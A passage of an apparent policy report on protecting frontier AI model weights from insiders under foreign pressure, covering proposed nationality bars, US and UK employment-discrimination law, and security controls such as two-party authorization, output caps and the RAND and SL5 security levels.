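Lee's office said in June that Democrats were blocking the bill in the Senate energy committee, which Lee chairs. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on August 13. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) predicted broad support from both parties, but AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists no co-sponsors and no action after introduction. Both versions will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes one first.

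### The case for a bar

A nationality bar is simple to apply because a security officer only has to check a passport and a visa. An employee can't get past it by charming an interviewer or leaving a relative off a form. Linwei Ding lied to Google's investigator about his outside work and kept his access, but a bar on Chinese citizens would have prevented him from accessing the files.

Barring people by nationality also avoids relying on vetting that may not work. US clearance judges disagree about the same family, and a private lab would know less than they do. Even a perfect interview would only describe the employee's situation on the day it took place, and an intelligence officer could visit her parents the following week.

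A supporter could add that a bar protects the employee. If Chinese citizens at a lab can't reach the model weights, foreign officers have less reason to threaten those employees' families to get the weights. This seems to me the most humane argument for a bar, though it depends on the officers knowing the rule and believing that the lab enforces it.

The argument works best where few outsiders need access, as at a weapons laboratory. At a frontier lab, foreign engineers built the model, and a bar would keep them from their own work. It also does nothing about the people it exempts. If the lab grants waivers to keep its best engineers, it has to vet them individually, which the bar was meant to avoid.

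### What the China Initiative produced

The United States has tried an approach focused on one country before. In November 2018, the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a program to prosecute economic espionage and other threats linked to the Chinese government. The program barred nobody from a job, so it is only indirect evidence of what a bar would do.

The program did catch spies. In 2021, a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who had tried to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. But prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or posts on grant forms and similar paperwork. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants by December 2021, and found that nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. That conviction rate makes the program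 look worse than it was, because some defendants were awaiting trial and others were in China, where US courts couldn't try them.

The academic cases went badly. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. Both men were born in China, but Hu was a Canadian citizen and Chen an American, so investigators focused on the Chinese government had pursued people who were no longer Chinese citizens.

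The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said his review had not found that prosecutors acted out of bias. But he said grouping the cases under one name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

### Whether scientists left

In their 2023 paper *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues tried to measure the effect on scientists. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities. About 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent intended to avoid applying for more.

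People who felt afraid may have been more likely to answer the survey, and many who think about leaving never go. So Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists' moves abroad through the addresses on their papers. Departures of Chinese-origin scientists from the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to China grew from about half to two-thirds. The increase was faster after 2018, but it had begun long before the China Initiative. More Chinese scientists were working in America by then, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans, so the program can't account for the whole increase.

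Later studies address part of that problem by using comparison groups. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 working paper, Robert Flynn and colleagues compared ethnically Chinese students with others as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American PhD program, and those who did come became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Many of the students who decided against the United States went to other English-speaking countries. The paper also estimates that hostility toward China reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent.

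Also in 2024, Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied a separate campaign in which the National Institutes of Health investigated researchers' foreign ties. They followed more than 113,000 American scientists and found that those who had collaborated with scientists in China became less productive than those who had collaborated with scientists in other countries, especially after adjusting for their papers' influence.

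The damage was therefore real but smaller than the survey answers suggest, and it fell more on newcomers than on people who had already settled. This fits Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that most of the leading Chinese-origin AI researchers they followed stayed at American institutions. But a lab that relied on such loyalty to get through a nationality bar would be taking a bigger risk, because none of those researchers had been locked out of their own work.

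There are early signs of what happens when people are barred by nationality. NASA cut Chinese nationals off from its computer systems and meetings in September 2025, according to AIP. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology, managers confirmed in February 2026 that non-citizens could stay for only three years, including time they had already spent there. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports that foreign researchers there were looking for new jobs and even new countries. An AI engineer in that position would find work more easily, since rival labs abroad would be glad to hire her.

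The rule may also drive away people it exempts. Most of the scientists in Xie's survey had thought about leaving, though many of them would have kept their access under the GATE Act because tenured professors often have green cards or US citizenship.

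## What discrimination law lets an employer ask: the General Motors and SpaceX cases

In 2023, the US Justice Department accused General Motors and SpaceX of going further than export law required. Both companies handled controlled technology, so they had a legitimate reason to find out which staff were foreign persons. But the department said General Motors demanded documents it didn't need, and SpaceX turned away people whom export law treats the same as Americans.

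### General Motors and the foreign passports

From at least July 2019 until at least September 2021, General Motors required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before employing them, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. Until May 2021, it also combined its export check with Form I-9, which US employers use to record that a new employee has permission to work. As a result, it asked non-citizens for extra or specific documents, although the law lets employees choose which valid ones to show.

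General Motors didn't need the passport for export compliance. A green card holder isn't a foreign person under export rules, so once the company had seen the card, it knew it didn't need a license. Requiring the passport could also have created a security problem, because a dissident whose passport had expired would have had to ask her old government for a new one to get the job.

General Motors denied breaking the law, and no judge ruled on the matter. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 and accept two years of monitoring. It also had to separate its export check from Form I-9, have different people answer questions about each, and store the records apart. Any form that asked about citizenship for export purposes had to explain the legal basis for asking.

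### SpaceX and the refugees

The Justice Department sued SpaceX that August, alleging that from September 2018 to May 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them. SpaceX had said publicly that export law let it hire only citizens and green card holders. The jobs at issue included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

SpaceX denied the charge and said it had hired hundreds of non-citizens, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*. The company then sued in Texas, arguing that the administrative judges who hear these cases held office unconstitutionally. In November 2023, a federal judge halted the department's case because he thought SpaceX would probably win its argument about how those judges are appointed.

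The department dropped the case in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) noted that it could be one of the first cases against Elon Musk's companies to be dropped under Trump, whom Musk was then advising. *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025), issued by OCAHO, the office hearing the case, gives no reason. The department can't bring the same case again, but nobody ruled on whether SpaceX had broken the law, so other employers can't take the outcome as permission to do what SpaceX did.

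### What the companies could have done

The department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers not to advertise a job as open only to citizens on the grounds that it involves controlled technology. It also advises them to check export status only for people whose work requires access to that technology, and to tell those people why they are being asked.

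A lab could follow this advice by asking a new employee one yes-or-no question: is she a US citizen or national, a green card holder, a refugee or a person with asylum? If she says yes, the lab may ask for proof, but export rules give it no reason to ask which country she came from. If she says no, the lab needs to know her citizenships and foreign residencies to work out whether it must get an export license.

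This is enough for export compliance, but it reveals almost nothing about exposure to foreign legal compulsion. Export rules don't require a lab to ask where an employee's parents live, so the lab can't use them to justify the question.

### Which law protects whom

Section 1324b of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, bars employers with more than three employees from using citizenship status to decide whom to hire or fire. It protects only US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, most green card holders and a few others, so it does not cover the engineer in California on a work visa. A green card holder can lose the protection by failing to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

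An employer may prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but this doesn't permit a citizens-only policy.

Section 1324b covers hiring and firing but not most decisions made during employment, so a lab that hired a green card holder and then kept him away from the model weights might not violate it. He could argue otherwise, because a judge who finds a violation may order the employer to lift restrictions on an employee's assignments, but that remedy may be meant for other situations.

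Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, bars employers from discriminating because of national origin in hiring, firing or the conditions of a job, which would probably include access to the weights. It protects everyone working in the United States, including people on work visas. An employer breaks the law if national origin was one motive for a decision, even if there were others.

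In 1969 the Farah clothing company refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, as a seamstress because it employed only US citizens. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc.* (1973), eight Supreme Court justices ruled for the company, holding that national origin means birthplace or ancestry and does not include citizenship. More than 96 percent of Farah's San Antonio employees were of Mexican ancestry, so the company wasn't excluding people of Mexican origin.

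Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that people are non-citizens only because they were born somewhere else. Congress partly adopted his view in 1986 by passing section 1324b, which would probably have protected Espinoza as a permanent resident.

The ruling would do little to protect a lab that barred only Chinese citizens, because Farah's rule applied to all foreigners. The justices warned that a citizenship rule is illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin, giving the example of a company that hires foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background but not Mexicans. A lab that accepted Canadians but rejected Chinese citizens would be much closer to that example than to Farah.

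An older law, Section 1981, may help the engineer on a work visa more. It gives "all persons" the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Congress extended it from citizens to all persons in 1870, in response to California laws that restricted Chinese immigrants.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a naturalized American claimed that Meta had passed him over for cheaper workers on visas. The court, whose rulings bind federal judges in California, held that section 1981 protects U.S. citizens from hiring discrimination based on their citizenship, although the Fifth Circuit had ruled the opposite. Meta didn't dispute that the law also protects non-citizens. So a California lab that refused the engineer a job because she is a Chinese citizen could face a claim under section 1981, and the gaps in section 1324b wouldn't protect it. Section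 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, but a written nationality rule would make the intent easy to prove.

### Whether a lab can claim a national security exception

Section 1324b allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII has an exception for jobs with a national security requirement under a federal security program, if the person hasn't met that requirement. A defense contractor can therefore refuse to put someone without a clearance in a job that needs one.

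A lab that bars Chinese citizens on its own judgment can't use either exception, even if it sincerely believes the policy protects the country, because the policy is neither a legal requirement nor a federal program. Title VII also lets an employer select by national origin where the job requires it, but courts read that exception narrowly, and a lab that could assess people individually would struggle to use it.

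Anthropic was in a different position in June 2026 because it was obeying the Commerce Department's order. That order mostly affected staff whom section 1324b doesn't protect, and it treated all foreign countries alike, as Farah had. Section 1981 has no written exception for such orders, but a court would be unlikely to punish a company for obeying one. Firing those employees would have been harder to defend, since the order restricted their access to the models, not their employment.

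If federal agencies start helping labs vet staff, as the president's June 2026 memorandum proposes, some labs may argue that they have joined a federal security program. That argument is untested, and it would be weak if the help were voluntary and the government set no requirement that employees had to meet.

### How federal enforcement has changed since 2025

The Justice Department still enforces section 1324b but now concentrates on employers that favor visa holders over Americans. In February 2026, it announced a settlement with a company whose AI tool had written job advertisements limited to people on certain visas. In April, it announced its ninth such settlement since 2025, in which the staffing company Compunnel agreed to pay $255,420 in penalties for discouraging US workers from applying. A lab that turned away a naturalized citizen because she was born in China might get less attention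 from the department than SpaceX did, but she could still bring her own claim.

The larger change concerns disparate impact, harm to a group from a rule that looks neutral. Under Title VII, an employer whose rule has this effect must show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative that also serves its needs. A question about relatives abroad is an obvious target for a disparate impact claim because immigrants are much more likely to have them.

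In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then moved to close pending complaints that relied on it alone, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that this liability conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Employment Law Worldview's *EEOC's Shifting Priorities and Strategies* explains that the office also wants a broader business-necessity defense and a requirement that workers who sue identify an alternative that would still meet the employer's goals.

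None of this repealed the statute, and employees can still sue. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes an opportunity for private lawsuits where the commission has withdrawn. Scott (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees labor law, accused the commission of ignoring the law and Supreme Court precedent.

A lab could lose even under the Justice Department's stricter reading. An employee denied access because her parents live in Chengdu could propose that the lab instead prevent anyone acting alone from copying the weights. If that protected the weights just as well, the lab would have trouble explaining why it needed to exclude her.

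### Five questions a lab might ask

Under federal law, an employer's legal risk usually comes from how it uses an answer, but the question itself can become evidence of why it rejected someone. California also bans questions that express a preference about national origin and are unrelated to the job. The table applies these rules to a lab that has no government order to follow.

| Question | Risk in the United States | When to ask | Whom to ask |
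|---|---|---|---|
| What is your nationality? | Safe for an export check, otherwise risky; often unlawful as a reason to reject someone | After a job offer | Only foreign persons whose work involves controlled technology |
| Where were you and your parents born? | Risky to ask, and unlawful as a reason to reject someone | Only if a license application requires a birthplace | Only the person who needs the license |
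| Do you have close relatives abroad, and where? | Risky | After an offer, before sensitive access | Everyone seeking that access |
| Do you own property abroad or travel there regularly? | Less risky | After an offer, before sensitive access | Everyone seeking that access |
| Do you have a contract with a foreign state, or income from one? | Safe if the lab applies it evenly | Before or after an offer, then every year | Everyone in the role |

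Waiting until after a job offer to ask about an applicant's family is mostly a precaution. She can't then claim that her answer kept her from getting the offer, though she could still sue if the lab withdrew it.

It matters more that the lab asks all employees about their relatives. A security team that asked only people with Chinese names would be discriminating intentionally, and business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination. The lab must also treat the answers consistently. If it restricts a Chinese-born engineer whose parents live in Shanghai, it should have a good reason for not restricting an Ohio-born colleague whose in-laws live in Shanghai.

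Clearance adjudicators give great weight to the country where a person's relatives live, but no court appears to have decided whether a private AI lab may do the same. A lab would have a stronger legal position if it considered the person's whole situation, including what access the job requires and whether the relatives depend on the foreign state, than if it automatically refused anyone with parents in China.

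The question about contracts is the safest because it concerns something the employee chose to do, and a salary from a foreign ministry creates the same conflict whoever receives it. Read literally, though, the question would cover a German who once taught at a public university, so the lab should ask about current payments and continuing obligations.

### Background reports that the employee can read

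All five questions go to the employee, who may lie. If a California lab hires an outside firm to investigate her character or way of life, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) requires the lab to tell her in writing what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security quotes his view that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He has a point, because a foreign intelligence service that sees which contacts an investigator found can tell which ones the investigator missed.

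The reply on privacy grounds is that secret reports contain mistakes that only their subject is likely to notice. Thousands of people share the name Wei Zhang in Roman letters, so an investigator can easily attach one man's military service to another man's file. The second man can't correct the error if he never sees the report.

ICRAA is also less of an obstacle than Lyons suggests. Its notice and permission rules don't apply when an employer is investigating suspected wrongdoing, and the investigating firm can withhold some of its sources. The conflict is therefore mainly about routine checks on people nobody suspects, and those people have the strongest claim to see what an investigator has written about them.

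Just Security proposes that the government keep sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation. It also suggests that Congress override ICRAA's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The override would achieve less than it seems, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires an employer to get an employee's permission for background reports and give her a copy before acting against her. A bare recommendation would be worse for the employee because, unlike an applicant for a security clearance, she might get no reasons or hearing and learn only that the government had advised against her.

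### Nationality under Britain's Equality Act

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines race to include color, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. A London lab that refused to give a Chinese citizen access to model weights because of her nationality would be committing direct discrimination, which employers cannot normally justify by citing a good business reason.

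In *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016), two Nigerian domestic workers argued that their employers had mistreated them because of their precarious immigration status. The UK Supreme Court ruled that such mistreatment was not nationality discrimination. British law thus protects nationality but not visa status. Section 1324b does protect some people by immigration status, but not an engineer on a work visa.

A London lab may check passports to confirm that new staff have the right to work, but it should check everyone and not use what it learns to decide who can be trusted. Questions about relatives, property and travel are easier to defend. They may indirectly disadvantage some nationalities, but the lab can justify them if they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting its model weights.

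The Equality Act also permits proportionate action to safeguard national security, and unlike Title VII it doesn't require a government security program. A private lab could therefore try to rely on this exception, but it would have to persuade an employment tribunal that it needed to exclude a whole nationality rather than assess people individually or tighten its controls for everyone.

An American order could put a lab in conflict with British discrimination law. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered foreign persons wherever they were, including British citizens in London. The Equality Act allows some nationality discrimination that British law requires, but has no such exception for American orders. The State Department wrote its contacts test in 2011 partly to spare foreign companies this kind of conflict, but Commerce's letter offered no similar alternative.

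## Access controls for model weights, tested against the cases

A lab has less reason to judge each employee's exposure to foreign legal compulsion if nobody can copy the model weights single-handedly. Several controls aim to ensure this, and a lab can adopt them without asking employees where their parents live.

### Keeping staff away from the file

Most people who work with a model need only its answers or the results of experiments on it, so they never need to open the file that holds its weights. A lab can keep that file on a few guarded machines and have staff send requests to a program that runs the model and returns only the output. Engineers can then use the model without being able to copy its weights.

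*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), for which RAND interviewed 32 experts, recommends this kind of interface and giving fewer people direct access. Some of the experts said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with direct access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface makes this disagreement less important, because people can do more of their work without direct access.

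Someone still has to maintain the machines, and an administrator can normally read whatever is in a computer's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip decrypts the weights only inside itself and encrypts data again before passing it to the rest of the computer. Before receiving any sensitive data, the chip must prove cryptographically which chip it is and what software it is running.

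RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that labs should adopt confidential computing next, though it wasn't ready for production use in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI labs, still identified gaps in the technology. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended partly on the host computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers did not design their protections to withstand physical attacks.

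Separation of duties and logging are older practices that also apply. Separation of duties divides a sensitive job among several teams so that none can complete it alone. For example, one team might write the code that runs beside the weights, while another tests and approves it and a third holds the encryption keys. Logging records who did what, but it deters misuse only if people know that someone reads the logs. The reader shouldn't be one of the people whose actions are logged. Google's logs contained evidence of Linwei Ding's uploads for months before anyone looked.

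### Twenty-three days at one megabyte per second

Weights take up a lot of space, which makes them slow to move if the lab limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total, and hardware caps all data leaving the guarded machines at 1 megabyte per second:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

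Without the cap, the same copy would take about four and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. The cap works even if the lab has misjudged the employee and missed every other warning. But it only slows the copying, so someone still has to notice the unusual traffic within those 23 days. Storing the weights at one byte each would halve the copying time.

Whether a lab can work under such a cap depends on how much legitimate data has to leave. Text is small, so 1 megabyte per second is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers. A public service sending answers to a million people at once, at 200 bytes per second each, needs 200 megabytes per second. A cap that high would let 2 terabytes leave in under three hours. The lab could split the service among 100 clusters of machines, each capped at 2 megabytes per second, so that 2 terabytes would take about 12 days to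 leave any one cluster, but it would then have to guard 100 copies of the weights.

This may be partly why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others said they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if a model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Otherwise, they say, a lab needs other controls.

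### When two people are not independent

Two-party authorization requires a second person's approval for any sensitive action. A lab can enforce it with software that blocks the action until the second person approves, or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone.

Suppose one in every 1,000 people with access is compromised, whether by threats, money or conviction. A compromised employee can get past a two-person control if the second person approves the request, even if that person isn't compromised. The chance that the control fails is therefore 1/1,000 multiplied by the chance that the second person approves a bad request from a compromised colleague. The chance that two independent people are both compromised is one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), but that figure leaves out approvals by people who aren't compromised. The table uses invented numbers to show how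 much the chance of approval matters.

| Relationship between the two | Chance that the second approves | Chance that the control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and the second person approves only if compromised | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same state can put pressure on both | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Close teammates, one of whom may recruit the other | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The second person is honest but approves half of all requests unread | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

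The last row shows the worst result, although it involves only one disloyal person. If the approver reads half the requests, the control is only twice as good as having none. Zoom and Microsoft both had a version of this problem. Xinjiang Jin's colleague in San Jose opened a dissident's account because Jin asked, and Microsoft's escorts entered instructions that many of them couldn't evaluate. An approver needs to understand the request, have time to read it, and be able to refuse a senior colleague without damaging their own career.

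A lab can reduce the risk in the second and third rows by choosing the approver at random from another team. If a state has compromised two employees and there are 50 eligible approvers, the system has a 1 in 50 chance of picking the second employee. Thiergart and colleagues include the federal government's advice to consider rotating the duty, which also makes collusion harder. Neither method requires the lab to record anyone's citizenship.

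The risk also depends on the size of the group, because the one-in-a-million figure is for a single pair. Even if everyone is independent, the chance that at least two people are compromised is about 1 in 840 in a group of 50 and about 1 in 4 in a group of 1,000. That is a strong reason to keep the group small, especially if people can choose their own approvers.

### From RAND's five levels to the SL5 standard

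RAND grouped these and many other measures into five security levels, each defined by the attackers a lab should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limits and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Multiparty authorization; interfaces that make copying harder |
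| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

An employee under foreign legal compulsion could fall under more than one of RAND's security levels. RAND put insiders at SL3, but it had in mind people such as disgruntled employees, who have access but few resources. An engineer backed by an intelligence service could have expert help and much more money, which would make her more like the attackers at SL4 and SL5. A lab that has reached SL3 may therefore be unprepared for her.

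The levels are also based on expert judgment, not on trials that measured how many thefts each measure stopped. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The invented example of a nationality ban assumed a control that stops 90 percent of theft attempts, but no public evidence supports that or any other figure.

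RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the task force's first draft standard, published in March 2026, after consulting security staff from frontier labs, including senior officials at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under the draft, the most sensitive weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and hardware would limit how much data could leave. Two authorized people would have to be present in the secure areas at all times. Any operation on the weights would need two approvals, at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group.

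The standard combines technical controls with vetting, including background checks and, for sensitive jobs, reporting of foreign contacts. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a capable state, and they say this makes two-party authorization particularly important. They also suggest that labs may need government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes a national program to reach the top level.

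### What labs say they do

Anthropic published one of the more specific accounts of how a lab protects its model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to the weights, a list of approved software for employees' devices, and early limits on outbound data. It expected to lower those limits until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

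Anthropic intended these controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Under its safety policy at the time, this level of security did not have to cover insiders compromised by a state. Two-party authorization would still obstruct such an employee, but Anthropic did not claim that its defenses as a whole could stop her.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that its offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. The report also disclosed a security incident in which nobody took model weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is quick, but an attacker's opportunity also depends on how long an incident goes unnoticed.

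Other companies have mostly spoken through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Foundational Security Practices* recommends limiting each person's access to what the job requires, separating duties, monitoring staff activity, and having two or more administrators cooperate on critical tasks. The recommendations draw on the member companies' publications and on talks with their security experts, but they don't show which controls each company has put in place.

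The Forum's director, Meserole, also sees less need for new methods than the SL5 Task Force does. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that many of the important controls for frontier AI are the same ones that protect other systems. This is true of approvals and logs but less true of the SL5 draft, which depends partly on security features that today's AI chips lack.

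### The complaints at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been warning managers about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

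OpenAI said that the shared repository does not contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. According to another source, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

Both accounts could be true. The weights may be well protected while research methods are much easier to reach, and the employees complained mostly about the methods. Outsiders can't check either account, because the critics are anonymous and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring investors and the government.

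### The controls against four cases

None of the people accused in the Zoom, Twitter, OpenAI and Google cases is known to have taken model weights. The table entries are therefore judgments about what would have happened if each employer had applied the same kind of control to whatever the person was after, such as user records, documents or conversations. They assume that allegations not yet proved in court are true, and some depend on how strictly the company enforced the control.

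| Control | Zoom | Twitter | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people with access | Slowed | Prevented Alzabarah's lookups | Prevented, if it included the conference room | Not touched |
| Two-party authorization | Slowed | Prevented the bulk lookups | Not touched | Slowed |
| Use without seeing or copying the raw data | Slowed | Prevented Alzabarah's lookups | Not touched | Slowed |
| Cap on outbound data | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched |
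| Hardware-protected computation | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched | Not touched |
| Logs that someone reads | Revealed | Revealed | Possibly revealed | Revealed |
| Separation of duties | Slowed | Prevented Abouammo's lookups | Not touched | Not touched |
| Sweeps for hidden devices | Not touched | Not touched | Revealed | Not touched |

Zoom restricted access, but Jin's American colleagues then fetched data for him. The first entry is therefore "slowed", and a second approval from one of those colleagues would probably have achieved little more. At Twitter, Ali Alzabarah could have kept the service running without seeing users' phone numbers. Separating duties would have stopped Ahmad Abouammo from both dealing with Saudi officials and looking up the accounts that interested them.

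Ding needed Google's documents for his job, so a shorter access list would not have excluded him. Requiring a second approval to copy them to a personal account would at least have forced him to explain himself to someone. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would hardly have delayed him, because even if each of the 14,000 pages took up a full megabyte, he could have copied them all in about four hours.

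*How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security team found the recorder during a routine sweep. RAND had included regular sweeps for unauthorized devices at SL3. Logs might have given an earlier warning. A court filing cited by AsiaOne accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan of using OpenAI's internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. An internal AI tool should open only documents that its user is allowed to read, or it can undo restrictions the lab has imposed elsewhere.

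The caps and protected chips fail in all four cases because they guard model weights, which none of these people took. A lab still has reason to use them, since the next insider may want the weights.

### What people remember and say aloud

A good training method can be worth more to a rival than a stolen model, because the rival can use it in every model it builds afterward. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The rival still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit.

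Methods are also spread across code, documents, chat messages, screens and people's memories, so a lab can't keep them on a few guarded machines. The 20 experts at RAND's workshop worried most about threats involving people, including bribery, extortion and employees who talk too much.

The report's main recommendation is to divide knowledge among teams so that few people know every part of a valuable method. A lab can start by sharing sensitive research only with those who need it, then add formal lists of who may know what and systems to enforce them. This would limit what any one person could reveal under pressure, though they would still remember their own part.

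### What the controls cost researchers

AI researchers often work by changing a line of code, running it and looking at the result. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so any code that accesses the weights would need testing and signing first. People who study a model's inner workings would probably be hindered most, because they need direct access to the weights. Others could keep experimenting more freely on the wider isolated network.

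The draft could also make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Each enclave must stay in one building, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

Protecting methods would intrude further into people's lives. At the highest level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, researchers could not work on sensitive methods from home, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. The experts generally agreed on the cost of such measures but disagreed on whether they were worth it. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders competing this closely "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

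These burdens would at least depend on a person's job rather than their citizenship. An engineer whose parents live in Chengdu would wait for the same approvals as a colleague from Ohio in the same job.

### What an employee under pressure can truthfully say

Suppose the engineer from California is visiting her parents when two officers ask her to get them the model weights. If her lab uses two-party authorization, she can tell them that no employee can do it alone. The system would assign a colleague to review her request and would record the attempt. The officers would have less reason to threaten her parents than if she were able to comply but refused, because the threat would not get them the weights.

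A nationality bar could protect an exposed employee in the same way as two-party authorization, but it would also take away her work. Either rule protects her only if the foreign officers know about it and believe it, so labs have good reason to publish that they have one. No public case shows officers dropping a demand because of such a rule.

Her answer also has to be true of everyone at the lab. If a founder or senior administrator can override the rule alone, that person becomes the obvious one to threaten. The officers could also ask the engineer to explain a training method instead, and she could not truthfully say she was unable to.

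## A graded assessment applied to four employees

A lab can arrange its systems so that no employee acting alone can copy the weights, but it still has to choose the people who run those systems. In July 2026, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed in Just Security that a lab should find out more about employees whose jobs would let them do more damage.

### Three depths of vetting

Under the proposal, most staff would get only a basic check of their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. Employees who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, would also go through a contacts review, modeled on the arms-export test of travel, business and other ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a full review, with a detailed questionnaire, continuing checks and criteria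 adapted from SEAD 4, the government's security clearance guidelines.

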